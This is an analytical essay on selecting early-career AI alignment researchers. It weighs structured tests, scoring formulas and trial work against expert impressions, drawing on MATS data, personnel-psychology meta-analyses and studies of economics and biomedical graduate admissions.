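# How well early research talent can be identified in AI alignment and other fields without agreed standards

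## What is being predicted, and how prediction is measured

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Newcomers mostly enter the field through fellowships, short programmes that pay people early in a research career to work on a project under an established researcher. For summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS, a large fellowship with sites in Berkeley and London, and about 120 (5.4%) got offers, according to the fellowship's analysis of its own selection (MATS, 2026). The overview *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that many other fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and puts the number of people finishing such programmes in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500.

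MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a full-time programme whose main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Each fellow joins a stream, which is a mentor or group of mentors who choose and supervise their own fellows. Fellows meet a mentor for at least an hour a week. Those who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts roughly 80% of those who applied got one.

People selecting applicants try to predict how good each applicant's research will be years later, using forms, tests, references and sometimes an interview or a short piece of trial work. Employers in other occupations also have to predict later performance from early evidence, but they usually know what good work looks like, whereas alignment researchers disagree about it.

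### A field before its first paradigm

Researchers disagree even about what "alignment" means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gathers several definitions of an aligned system, including one that follows human values, one that pursues the goals its designers had in mind, and one that a developer can tune to the norms of a particular community of users. These goals can conflict, so progress on one may not count as progress on another.

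Researchers often call a field preparadigmatic when its members do not yet share methods, model results and standards of good work. The word comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In his narrower sense of the term, a paradigm is a past achievement that a scientific community takes as its model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, such a model suggests new puzzles and ways of solving them, and supplies the standard for judging a proposed solution. For a selection committee, the lack of that standard matters most.

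*The Route to Normal Science* (Kuhn, 1962) describes research on electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. One group took attraction and friction as the basic phenomena and put off studying conduction. Another thought of electricity as a fluid, which made conduction central but left many attractive and repulsive effects unexplained. Several of the fluid theorists tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the best argument for the theory that united the field. From then on, electricians broadly agreed on which experiments were worth doing.

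Suppose someone had run a fellowship for electricians in 1745. Nollet, by mid-century the most influential electrician on the Continent, would have been an obvious mentor, and Nollet's ratings an obvious way to tell which fellows were promising. Franklin later recalled that Nollet outlived his own school, with a single disciple left in it. A fellow could have earned top marks from the best-regarded judge available and still have spent a career on the losing side. (Kuhn insists that members of the losing schools were real scientists who made real contributions, so the career need not have been a waste.)

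Many people think alignment is pre-paradigmatic. Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they reason), applies the term to alignment generally in its short note *Pre-paradigmatic*, because the field has no agreed set of concepts, theories or methods. The note grants that researchers broadly agree on a cluster of problems. The term is loose, though. One participant in *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress* doubted that the people who use it share a precise meaning, and noted that most of them seem not to have read Kuhn.

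*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research by how people check it. Some work can be checked by whether a number improves. In ordinary empirical science, researchers argue about what an experiment showed, but they can run another one. In conceptual work, such as identifying new ways that AI could cause harm or clarifying what agency is, they can only think and argue further, and Carlsmith judges that people have a weak record of evaluating such work. Carlsmith also reports that some people regard conceptual alignment research as nearly the only kind that matters, while others regard it as irrelevant. This is one well-placed observer's impression, not a survey, but if it is even roughly right, two competent assessors could read the same application and disagree about whether the applicant's best work was worth doing.

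On the same account, though, a lot of empirical alignment research already looks like normal science, Kuhn's name for work within a paradigm. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) goes further, arguing that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, was never preparadigmatic. Sharkey's reason is that the subfield took nearly all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience, along with much of its sense of what counts as a contribution, such as showing that a particular neuron takes part in an interesting computation. Sharkey concedes that someone who treats interpretability as part of machine learning could fairly conclude the opposite.

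Progress on some alignment problems can now also be measured numerically. In 2026 Anthropic scored methods for reducing ten alignment failures, including deception, by what fraction of the gap between baseline and perfect performance each method closed. This let it compare ideas from AI agents directly with ideas from experienced researchers. A good result on this measure is hard to dispute, though someone must first decide which failures are worth measuring.

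The label fits some parts of alignment better than others, and what mentors look for reflects this. For summer 2026, an agent foundations stream at MATS told applicants that fit was roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, while an interpretability stream there put heavy weight on carrying out projects quickly.

### Predictors, criteria and the link between them

Personnel psychologists call anything known about an applicant at selection, such as a test score, a reference or a publication record, a predictor. They judge it against a later outcome, which they call the criterion. In ordinary jobs the criterion is usually a supervisor's rating, which *Selection tests work better than we think they do* describes as widely considered the primary criterion. The equivalent at MATS is the mentor's rating. Papers, citations and jobs in the field are other possible criteria, and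 each is a proxy for what people care about, which is whether the research helped.

Validity is the correlation between a predictor and a criterion (the outcome being predicted), from 0 (no use) to 1 (perfect prediction). It depends on the criterion, so a test has no single validity. For example, a coding test might have a validity of 0.4 for mentors' ratings and 0 for influence ten years later.

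Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different assessors, give the same person the same score. Noise in either the test or the outcome measure lowers the observed correlation between them. The standard formula gives the observed correlation as the underlying correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the underlying correlation is 0.5, the test has a reliability of 0.8 and mentor ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √0.4, or about 0.32. An unreliable test leads a programme to pick worse people, while unreliable ratings only hide how well it picked. With perfectly reliable ratings, the observed correlation in this example would have been about 0.45.

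That correction assumes the noise is random, but in a field without agreed standards some of it may be systematic. If two mentors disagree because they belong to rival schools, averaging their ratings gives a compromise between the schools that may be no closer to the truth than either school's view.

When the outcome is a yes or no, analysts often use the AUC instead, which is the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen non-success. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If scores follow a normal distribution and success means being in the top tenth, a validity of 0.3 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66. A high AUC can mislead if the "success" is a selector's decision, because a predictor can forecast what selectors will do without forecasting anything about research. Several of the AUCs in the analysis by MATS are for predicting whether any stream ranked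 the applicant or whether MATS admitted them.

The success of a programme's alumni also depends on both whom it picked and how much it improved them. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and that its research has received more than 17,000 citations. These are creditable numbers, but they partly reflect what MATS gave its fellows, which for summer 2027 includes a mentor, a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing. If the training were good enough, even fellows chosen by lottery might have impressive careers. Comparing fellows with rejected applicants does not separate selection from training either, because having a fellowship on one's record helps in getting the job that then counts as success. To isolate selection, one would need to follow applicants whose treatment did not depend on their scores. The applicant most likely to succeed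 may also be a poor choice for a programme that wants to make a difference, if that person would have done the same work without it.

### What a validity of 0.3 buys

A programme close to MATS in size, with 2,200 applicants and 110 places, might take the top 5% on some overall score. If scores and later performance are both normally distributed, the chosen applicants' scores would average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean of the pool. The textbook chapter *Tests, Decisions and Outcomes* explains that multiplying this average by the score's validity gives their expected performance. With a validity of 0.3, they would be expected to perform 0.62 standard deviations above the average applicant.

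Another measure is the share of those chosen who turn out to be successes. Taylor and Russell worked out how to calculate it in 1939, and *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* gives the formula as the probability that an applicant clears both the predictor cutoff and the performance cutoff, divided by the probability of clearing the predictor cutoff. With success again meaning the top tenth of performers, about 24.5% of those chosen are successes, compared with 10% if the programme chose at random. The table gives this share for other validities.

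| Validity | Average performance of those chosen (standard deviations above applicant mean) | Chosen who are in the top tenth | Chosen who are below the applicant mean | Share of the top tenth who get a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 14% | 42% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 24.5% | 26% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 39% | 12% | 19% |

The 0.3 test can look strong or weak depending on which figures are cited. A defender can point out that it selects about two and a half times as many top performers as a lottery would, 27 rather than 11 in a cohort of 110. A critic can reply that it accounts for only 9% of the variation in performance (0.3 squared), that a quarter of the people selected are worse than the average applicant, and that it missed 193 of the 220 best.

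The defender compares the test with chance, while the critic compares it with a perfect test. Validity measures where the test falls between the two, at least for averages. A perfect predictor would have gained 2.06 standard deviations, and a validity of 0.3 captures 30% of that. The critic's figure of 193 also needs correcting, because there were 220 people in the top tenth and only 110 places, so even a perfect test would have turned away half of them. Selectivity makes a weak predictor worth having, since the programme takes people only from the top of the score distribution, but it is also why the programme rejects so many good people.

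A single cohort is too small to tell these cases apart with any confidence. If a programme had ratings for 110 randomly chosen applicants and found a correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.46, which covers most of the table. Real programmes also face range restriction, because they have ratings only for the people they admitted. A correlation measured only among people who were already selected differs from, and is usually lower than, the correlation among all applicants.

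How useful a correlation of 0.3 is also depends on the selectors' task, and "identifying talent" can refer to at least three. One is screening, which means removing people who are unlikely to succeed. A test with a correlation of 0.3 is decent at this. If the programme rejects the bottom 30% of scorers, it loses only about 14% of the future top tenth, and its mentors have several hundred fewer applications to read.

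Ranking good applicants against one another is much harder. Between two applicants picked at random from the whole pool, the one with the higher score performs better about 60% of the time. If both are in the top 5% by score, the figure drops to about 53%, barely better than a coin toss. A committee therefore needs new information to order the applicants in, for example, places 100 to 120 on a shortlist.

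The 0.3 test misses most of the rare outstanding people. Of 2,200 applicants, 22 will be in the top 1% of performers, and the test gives places to about 4 of them. That is roughly four times as many as a lottery would find, but the programme rejects the other 18 or so. Whether that is tolerable depends on how a field makes progress. If most progress comes from a large number of competent people, the average gain of 0.62 standard deviations is the most relevant measure. If a handful of people account for most of it, the average is a poor guide to the test's value, and the normal distribution describes research output poorly among the top performers, who matter most in that case. The normal distribution is in any case an assumption of the model, and nobody has established that it holds for alignment researchers.

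It is unclear which row of the table alignment programmes belong in, and there are three main views. The first is that structured assessment, meaning tests, interviews and scored records that treat every applicant alike, predicts research performance moderately well even in a young field. The second is that only first-hand observation of someone's research is much use. This view has support among employers. After 23 interviews in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders, MATS reported that the dominant signal in hiring was having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. The third and most sceptical view is that early judgements are mostly noise, so luck affects who gets a place more than any visible difference between applicants does.

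## The case for structured tests, interviews and past records

People who favour structured assessment want selectors to assess every applicant the same way and combine the scores by a fixed rule, instead of forming an overall impression of each person. Psychologists have been testing both ideas for about a century. Most of their subjects were ordinary employees, students or patients, but several studies have followed people who went on to do research.

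### Which methods predict performance in ordinary jobs

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of research on 19 selection methods, and their figures were the standard ones for more than two decades. They took their estimates from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and adjusted most of the estimates upwards to allow for noise in supervisors' ratings and for range restriction. The figures therefore describe how well a method would work on a whole pool of applicants if the ratings were perfectly reliable.

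Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier researchers had corrected far too much for range restriction, though some specialists dispute this. Their revised validity estimates were typically 0.1 to 0.2 lower. Their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), lists the old and new estimates side by side and shows how much each method's validity varies from one setting to another.

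| Method | Validity, Schmidt and Hunter | Validity, Sackett and colleagues | Validity that nine settings in ten exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biographical form, scored from past data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
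| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The two interview rows give the most direct evidence that structure helps. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate much the same questions and scores the answers on a common scale, while an unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. On the newer figures, structure more than doubles an interview's validity. If a programme could interview everyone and take the top 5%, those chosen would perform on average 0.87 standard deviations above the pool with structured interviews, and 0.39 above it with unstructured ones. Years of experience predict almost nothing about performance.

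In both sets of figures, some of the best methods are closely tied to the job. In a work sample test, the applicant does part of the job, while a job knowledge test measures what the applicant knows about it. Sackett and colleagues conclude that sampling the work generally works better than measuring broad traits such as personality. But work samples and knowledge tests suit people who already have some training, which is a little awkward for a fellowship that wants newcomers. Structured interviews have less of this problem, but no programme can easily give one to 2,000 people.

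The estimated validity of cognitive ability tests fell more than that of almost any other predictor. Schmidt and Hunter had made these tests central to selection, based on a study of 32,000 employees in 515 jobs, but Sackett and colleagues now rank them fifth. They also cite a newer meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century, which found a validity of only 0.23. Research might be an exception, because in the older data the tests' validity rose with the complexity of the job, from 0.23 for unskilled work to 0.58 for professional and managerial work. However, those figures include the corrections that Sackett and colleagues reject. Ability tests have also long been strong predictors of how much people learn in training, which is relevant because a fellowship is partly training, but nobody had rechecked that finding under the new corrections when Sackett and colleagues wrote.

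Results also vary widely around these averages. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of settings range from 0.18 to 0.66. Some of this variation probably comes from the quality of the interviews, since organisations design their own and differ in how much care they take. A programme that adopts structured interviews therefore can't count on getting the average of 0.42. Biographical forms have a slightly lower average, but the low end of their range is higher. To use one, an employer asks about past experiences and weights each answer by how well it predicted performance among earlier staff, which requires a large number of earlier staff.

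Defenders of structured assessment can reasonably reply to the lower estimates that few employers rely on a single method. Sackett and colleagues calculated the combined validity of six common methods: an ability test, a biographical form, a conscientiousness scale, a structured interview, an integrity test and a test of judgement in workplace situations. It was 0.66 with the old estimates and is 0.61 with the new ones. Leaving out the ability test lowers the combined validity by only 0.05 with the new estimates, compared with 0.20 with the old ones. The revision therefore weakens the case for testing in general much less than the case for any one test. However, the 0.61 is calculated from averages with the best possible weights, so an employer who used the same six methods would probably do somewhat worse.

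### Why a fixed rule tends to beat an overall impression

In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole in Illinois. To predict who would succeed on parole, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each person, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, believe this was the first comparison of its kind.

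A 1943 study by Sarbin is closer to the problem a selection committee faces. It compared college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test and the student's school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus interest and personality tests, an eight-page form about the student's background and an interview. Despite this extra information, they predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did and men's grades less well.

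By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, and Meehl reviewed them in a book that upset many clinical psychologists. In every study, the formula did at least as well as the expert. Grove later collected 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula did clearly better in 64 of them and the experts in 8, while the other 64 showed no clear difference. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as that between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), which reported the full analysis, put the formula's average advantage at about 10%. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and they never had less.

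A formula takes little effort to apply once someone has written it, so it is preferable even when it only matches the experts, as it did in nearly half the studies. Its 10% advantage also appears larger for work and study. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, pooled 25 samples in 2013 in which experts and a formula had predicted the same outcome from similar information.

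| Criterion | Samples | Correlation, formula | Correlation, judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Kuncel and colleagues did not correct these figures for noisy ratings or range restriction, but they did lower the formulas' scores, because a formula fits the people it was built on better than it fits new people. A harsher version of that adjustment lowers the formulas' figure for job performance to 0.40 and removes their advantage in predicting advancement.

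The last row should worry defenders of the formula most, because judgement did as well as the formula there, and its criteria (faculty evaluations, comprehensive exams and finishing the degree) come closest in the table to success in research training. But the formula was ahead in two of the three samples, by 0.50 to 0.42 and by 0.40 to 0.19, and the second of these compared it with a graduate admissions committee. The overall tie comes from the third sample, 38 students in 1964, where faculty ratings reached an unusually high 0.74. A sample that small and old doesn't support much of a conclusion in either direction.

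Why should experts lose to a sum? Kuncel and colleagues explain it with the lens model, a theory of judgement from the psychologist Brunswik. Suppose an expert looks at several pieces of evidence about each applicant, and has no insight beyond that evidence. The validity of the expert's judgements is then the product of three numbers:

validity of judgement = validity of the best formula × quality of the expert's weights × consistency

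The quality of the weights is the correlation between what the best formula predicts and what the expert's own typical weights would predict. Consistency is how closely the expert's actual judgements follow those typical weights. With 0.8 for each, which would be respectable, a formula with a validity of 0.44 becomes a judge with a validity of 0.44 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.28. That happens to be the gap in the table for job performance. (The two values of 0.8 are only an illustration.)

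When selectors make an exception to their own rule, they are usually adding noise. A selector who ignores a low test score for one applicant but not for another may have noticed something real, and the full model has a term for such insight. But when researchers estimate that term, it is usually zero or very small. A formula built from an expert's past judgements, which applies the expert's usual rule to every case, also tends to predict better than the expert.

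A small fellowship that lacks the data to build a formula can, according to Kuncel and colleagues, take weights from published research or average several experts' opinions about how much each score should count. Precise weights matter little. Grove and Meehl point to a body of work in which equal weights, and even randomly scrambled ones, did remarkably well. They also expect a rule that experts write down together to do at least as well as the experts' case-by-case decisions.

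Selection can still use expert opinion. Grove and Meehl would let a formula include a skilled clinician's rating, and Kuncel and colleagues think that people are good at gathering information but bad at combining it. A mentor can still read a research proposal and give it seven out of ten, and the formula then combines that score with the other information about the candidate.

The weights in a formula can be quite wrong without much harm, but the formula would fail badly if one of them had the wrong sign. Kuncel and colleagues say that nobody has ever observed a predictor's weight suddenly switching from positive to negative. Such a switch is easier to imagine in a field with rival schools, so the risk may matter for alignment. A string of papers on making models more capable could count in favour of an applicant to one stream and against the same applicant in another, if the second mentor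 thinks such work makes the problem worse. A programme could let each stream write its own rule, but it couldn't then learn much from pooling their results.

### Early scores and later research

Economists have studied their own admissions more thoroughly than most fields have. In *The Search for Economics Talent*, Grove and Wu (not the Grove who worked with Meehl) took all 344 people who applied to a top-five economics PhD programme in 1989, including those it rejected, and looked them up 17 years later. Two members of the admissions committee had each scored most of the applicants from 0 to 9, and the study added the two scores together.

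An applicant whose total score was one standard deviation higher (about 4 points out of 18) was 16 percentage points more likely to have completed a PhD somewhere. Among those who completed one, the same difference in score went with a 15-point higher chance of having published at least one refereed article and a 9-point higher chance of having published in one of four leading journals. The 9-point difference is large relative to the 18% of this group who had published in those journals.

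Grove and Wu also compared the committee's scores with a statistical model built from basic facts in the file, such as test scores, the type of undergraduate institution and how prominent the referees were. For predicting whether someone would publish at all, the model had a pseudo R-squared (a measure of fit that is 0 for a useless model and rises towards 1) of 0.094, the committee's scores 0.084, and the two together 0.129. The model's small lead is probably not real, because Grove and Wu fitted its nine variables to the same people it was predicting. When they weighted publications by journal quality, the committee's scores alone did slightly better than the model.

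The committee had information that the model lacked, including transcripts and what the referees had written, and its scores improved the prediction each time, so this result does not add to the evidence for formulas over judgement. It is still consistent with the case for structure. The useful judgements were scores that two readers gave on a common scale and that were added by a fixed rule, and the best predictions came from treating those scores as one more input.

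The committee's scores did miss some of the promise of applicants who had studied abroad. Only 16% of these applicants had a letter from a prominent or active economist, compared with 42% of applicants from US colleges. Yet those who finished a PhD were 17 percentage points more likely to publish in the four leading journals than otherwise similar graduates of US colleges, and the gap was the same after controlling for the committee's scores. A letter from a well-known referee is a good signal, but a programme that relies on such letters will overlook people who don't have access to those referees.

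Athey, Katz and colleagues (2007), in *What Does Performance in Graduate School Predict?*, gathered records on 1,029 students who entered graduate economics programs at Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Chicago in the 1990s. All the students had to pass first-year courses or exams in the same core subjects, so their grades are an unusually uniform measure. Students who scored 20 percentiles higher in both microeconomics and macroeconomics were 9.5 percentage points more likely to start their careers in a top-20 economics department, as about 20% of all the students did. The admissions committees' rankings predicted grades fairly well, with students ranked 30 places higher scoring about 7 percentiles higher, but the rankings did not predict job placement, even when they were the only predictor used.

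To some extent this shows that exams predict better than impressions, but the comparison favoured the grades. The rankings cover only admitted students, and this range restriction tends to weaken their correlation with later outcomes. The grades came a year later, and from the same faculty whose good opinion helps a student on the job market, so a strong first year may have helped partly by impressing them. All the predictors together explained little of the variation in placement. The R-squared for the rank of a student's first job was 0.06, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.25, and no placement model exceeded 0.12. Athey and colleagues concluded that there is no easily recognisable profile of a future star.

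A study of advisers gives some indirect support to the idea that promise is visible early. Economics students with prolific advisers publish more, but Angrist found much weaker evidence of an adviser effect when comparing whole departments. This suggests that successful advisers mainly attract students who were likely to do well anyway. If so, the students or their advisers could already tell something about the students' prospects when the dissertations began.

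The evidence from biology is less encouraging for tests. In *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017) followed all 280 students who entered the University of North Carolina's biomedical PhD programme from 2008 to 2010. They grouped the students by the number of first-author papers they had published by July 2016. Fifty had three or more, 151 had one or two, and 79 had none. The groups did not differ in their admission test scores, undergraduate grades or months of earlier research experience. Most applicants also had five half-hour interviews with faculty members, who each gave a score. Among the 142 students with enough scores on record, the average interview score was unrelated to later papers.

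Only the referees' ratings predicted how many first-author papers students published. Three referees each rated the applicant on a five-step scale from "Exceptional" to "Below Average", and Hall and colleagues averaged the three ratings. The 78 students with the best ratings published an average of 1.92 first-author papers, while students with middling or lower ratings published about 1.14, a difference of a little more than half a standard deviation. However, students with no papers of any kind had slightly better ratings than those who had published only as minor authors.

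Both sides can use this result. Referees rated every applicant on the same fixed scale, and the ratings were simply averaged, as defenders of structure recommend. The failure of the half-hour conversations also fits the poor record of unstructured interviews elsewhere. On the other hand, the referees had typically supervised the applicant's research, so they may have learned what they knew from watching the work and used the scale only to record it. Like Athey and colleagues, Hall and colleagues could follow only the students who got in.

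Tests identify talent much better when they are hard enough to distinguish between very able people. At the International Mathematical Olympiad each year, teenagers from around the world attempt the same six problems for a maximum score of 42. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the later careers of about 4,700 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations, so a ten-point lead at 17 or 18 predicts over a quarter more papers. A high score might itself cause later success, by raising a student's confidence or helping them get into a better university. Agarwal and Gaule could not test this for the scores themselves, but in a 2018 draft they attributed the relationship to talent rather than to early success leading to more success.

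They also found that participants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations than equally talented participants from rich countries. The test had identified their talent, but their circumstances then prevented much of the work they could have done. This is a reason for selectors to prefer tests to records, because someone who judged the same people by their publications at 30 would have ranked many of them too low.

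Scores on a much more ordinary test show a similar pattern. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, followed 1,586 people for more than 25 years. All had been in the top 1% for ability as children and had taken the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, by the age of 13. The higher their early score, the more likely they were to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults. This was true within each level of education, so the scores were not just predicting who would get a doctorate. The result also counts against the common belief that ability stops mattering above some threshold. But having at least one patent or paper is a low bar that most applicants to a research fellowship would probably clear.

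Past publications have produced the strongest predictions in the literature on selection. In *Predicting Scientific Success*, Acuna, Allesina and Kording (2012) predicted the h-index of about 3,000 neuroscientists five years ahead. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The predictions used each scientist's current h-index, number of papers, years since their first paper and two facts about the journals. They had an R-squared of 0.67, which is a correlation of about 0.82.

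Most of this is an artefact. An h-index can't fall, so a forecast of someone's future total consists largely of the total they already have. Suppose that scientists' current scores have a standard deviation of 10, and that their gains over the next five years have a standard deviation of 4 and are unrelated to their current scores. The current score would then "predict" the future one with an R-squared of 100/116, or 0.86, despite containing no information about future work. Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013) made this criticism in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science* and tested such models on 762 careers in physics, biology and mathematics. They found that cumulative measures had greatly exaggerated the models' accuracy, and that the forecasts were worst for young researchers, the only group that matters for a fellowship. A publication record may still be useful evidence about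 an applicant, but the accuracy of these h-index forecasts doesn't show how useful.

### When researchers disagree about good work

Almost all of these studies judge research by papers, citations or jobs, in fields that broadly agree on what those are worth. Grove and Wu could weight publications with an index that gives an article in the *American Economic Review* 100 points and one in *Economic Inquiry* 4.7. Some economists would dispute the exact numbers, but few would reverse the order. In a similar index for alignment, researchers who think only conceptual work matters would want the opposite ranking from those who think it is irrelevant. A critic can therefore accept every correlation above and still deny that any of them applies to alignment.

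Defenders can answer that ordinary jobs don't have clean measures of performance either. Supervisors often disagree about the same employee, especially when the work is hard to define. Sackett and colleagues cite reliabilities of 0.61 for ratings of non-managers and 0.46 for ratings of managers. Assessment centres, in which candidates spend a day or so on simulated management tasks, still predict managers' performance with a validity of about 0.33 after correction. This answers the complaint that ratings in alignment are noisy, but not that they are partisan.

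A 1941 study is more relevant because psychiatry was then far from a settled science. Wittman devised a scale to predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve after electroshock therapy. It had 30 items, including whether the patient's character was more "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic", and Wittman set the weights by judgement from earlier studies. Few psychiatrists today would defend the theory behind such items, but Grove and Meehl report that the scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve. The psychiatric staff correctly identified 52% and 49%.

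So a formula can work without a sound theory of what it predicts. But the staff could eventually recognise whether a patient was better. Success in much empirical alignment work can also be judged afterwards, so the evidence from other fields should carry over reasonably well. In conceptual work, researchers may not agree on whether a project succeeded even after it is finished.

For that harder case, defenders appeal to general ability. In the data of Athey and colleagues, grades in the three core subjects correlated at about 0.55, so students who did well in one tended to do well in the others. Perhaps the skills that rival schools of alignment require also overlap, in which case a test of clear reasoning or programming would be useful whichever school turned out to be right. This is plausible for screening out weak applicants but less so for picking the best, where the schools want different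 things. Three courses in one economics department are also much more alike than two rival research programmes, so the skills may overlap less in alignment.

The better argument for scoring applicants by a rule is that a mentor who goes by impressions also needs some idea of what good research is, and gets it from the same divided field. A rule doesn't solve that problem, but it removes the inconsistency that impressions add. A written rule also leaves a record, so the programme can check years later which scores were informative. People still have to choose what the rule should predict, however. In 1745, for example, a formula that accurately predicted Nollet's ratings would only have found more people he approved of.

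## The case for watching people do research

Scoring applicants by a rule requires writing down in advance what a good answer looks like. People who trust only first-hand observation doubt that anyone can do this for the abilities that matter most in research. They think these abilities are largely tacit, meaning that experienced researchers can use them and recognise them in others but can't fully put them into words.

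The usual example is research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. A researcher with good taste drops a dead end early, thinks of the mundane explanation for an exciting result, and can tell when the evidence is strong enough to stop. These decisions come up unpredictably over weeks or months, and each depends on the details of the project. An examiner could ask about them in a test, but knowing that people should abandon failing projects is much easier than noticing that one's own project is failing. Someone who had worked alongside the applicant would have seen whether they noticed when a project was failing.

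The argument has extra force in a preparadigmatic field, which has no agreed core of subjects for an examiner to test.

### What employers trust

Most of the people MATS interviewed in late 2025 were team leads, programme leads, founders or hiring managers, and most of the discussion was about technical work. The interviewees considered having worked with someone, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose standards they knew, far more informative than credentials, job interviews or even publications. This is partly because senior researchers are scarce and each can supervise only a few juniors well, so a bad hire uses up supervision that the organisation can't replace. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, which is hard to judge from a CV.

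The interviewees found ordinary academic references of little use ("every professor says their students are brilliant"). They wanted each MATS mentor to complete a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. So even employers who rely on observation want observers' reports to have some structure.

This is evidence about what employers trust, and they could be wrong. An employer learns how its own hires turned out but rarely learns what became of the people it rejected. Many employers also trust unstructured interviews, which have a poor record. MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, and it has a stake in them because fellowships like its own supply many of the references that employers want. But these employers are hiring for alignment work, which the personnel literature hardly covers.

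### Longer trials or more of them

The interviewees also wanted to assess candidates for longer, because three-month fellowship projects often don't reveal who is independent and who only does well under close supervision. Yet some also suggested four-week work trials, which are hard to reconcile with the wish for longer assessments. These trials would produce less research, but an organisation could screen four or five times as many people.

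A shorter trial lets an organisation see more people but learn less about each. Suppose an organisation hiring five people can afford either three-month trials for 10 candidates or four-week trials for 45. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best five of 10 will average 0.74 standard deviations above their group's mean, and the best five of 45 will average 1.65. If the long trial has a validity of 0.6, its five hires should perform 0.6 × 0.74, or 0.44, standard deviations above the average candidate. The short trial could match that with a validity of 0.27.

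Four weeks would easily be enough if assessors learned about people at a steady rate. Suppose 12 weeks of observation gives a reliability of 0.8. The standard formula for shortening a test gives four weeks a reliability of 0.57, which lowers the validity only from 0.6 to about 0.51. People hired after the short trial would perform 0.84 standard deviations above the average candidate, almost twice the gain from the long trial.

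That comparison overstates the short trial's advantage, because the 35 extra candidates would come from lower down the list. If the organisation had ranked 200 applicants using a test with a validity of 0.3, the top 10 would average about 0.62 standard deviations above the mean applicant, and the top 45 about 0.40. That difference cancels a little over half of the short trial's advantage.

A bigger problem is that assessors probably don't learn about a candidate at a steady rate. If a supervisor gives close guidance for the first month, nobody can tell how the candidate would manage without it, and trying out 45 people doesn't help. So the right length of a trial depends on the job. Most technical organisations told MATS that they currently want people who can run experiments quickly on an established research agenda, and four weeks may well be enough to spot them. But a majority expected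 people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. Those people would be much harder to identify in a month.

### Three trials in practice

A programme can partly avoid this trade-off by giving many people a short task and only the best of them a long one. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, does this in a MATS stream. In the round that closed in August 2025, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem they chose, then submitted a write-up of what they had learned. This is a trial task, a work sample for research that lasts from a few hours to a few weeks. About 32 applicants then joined a paid five-week online phase, which ended with two weeks of full-time research in pairs. The eight or so with the best projects went on to 12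 weeks of in-person research. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) lists the same stages and numbers for the following round.

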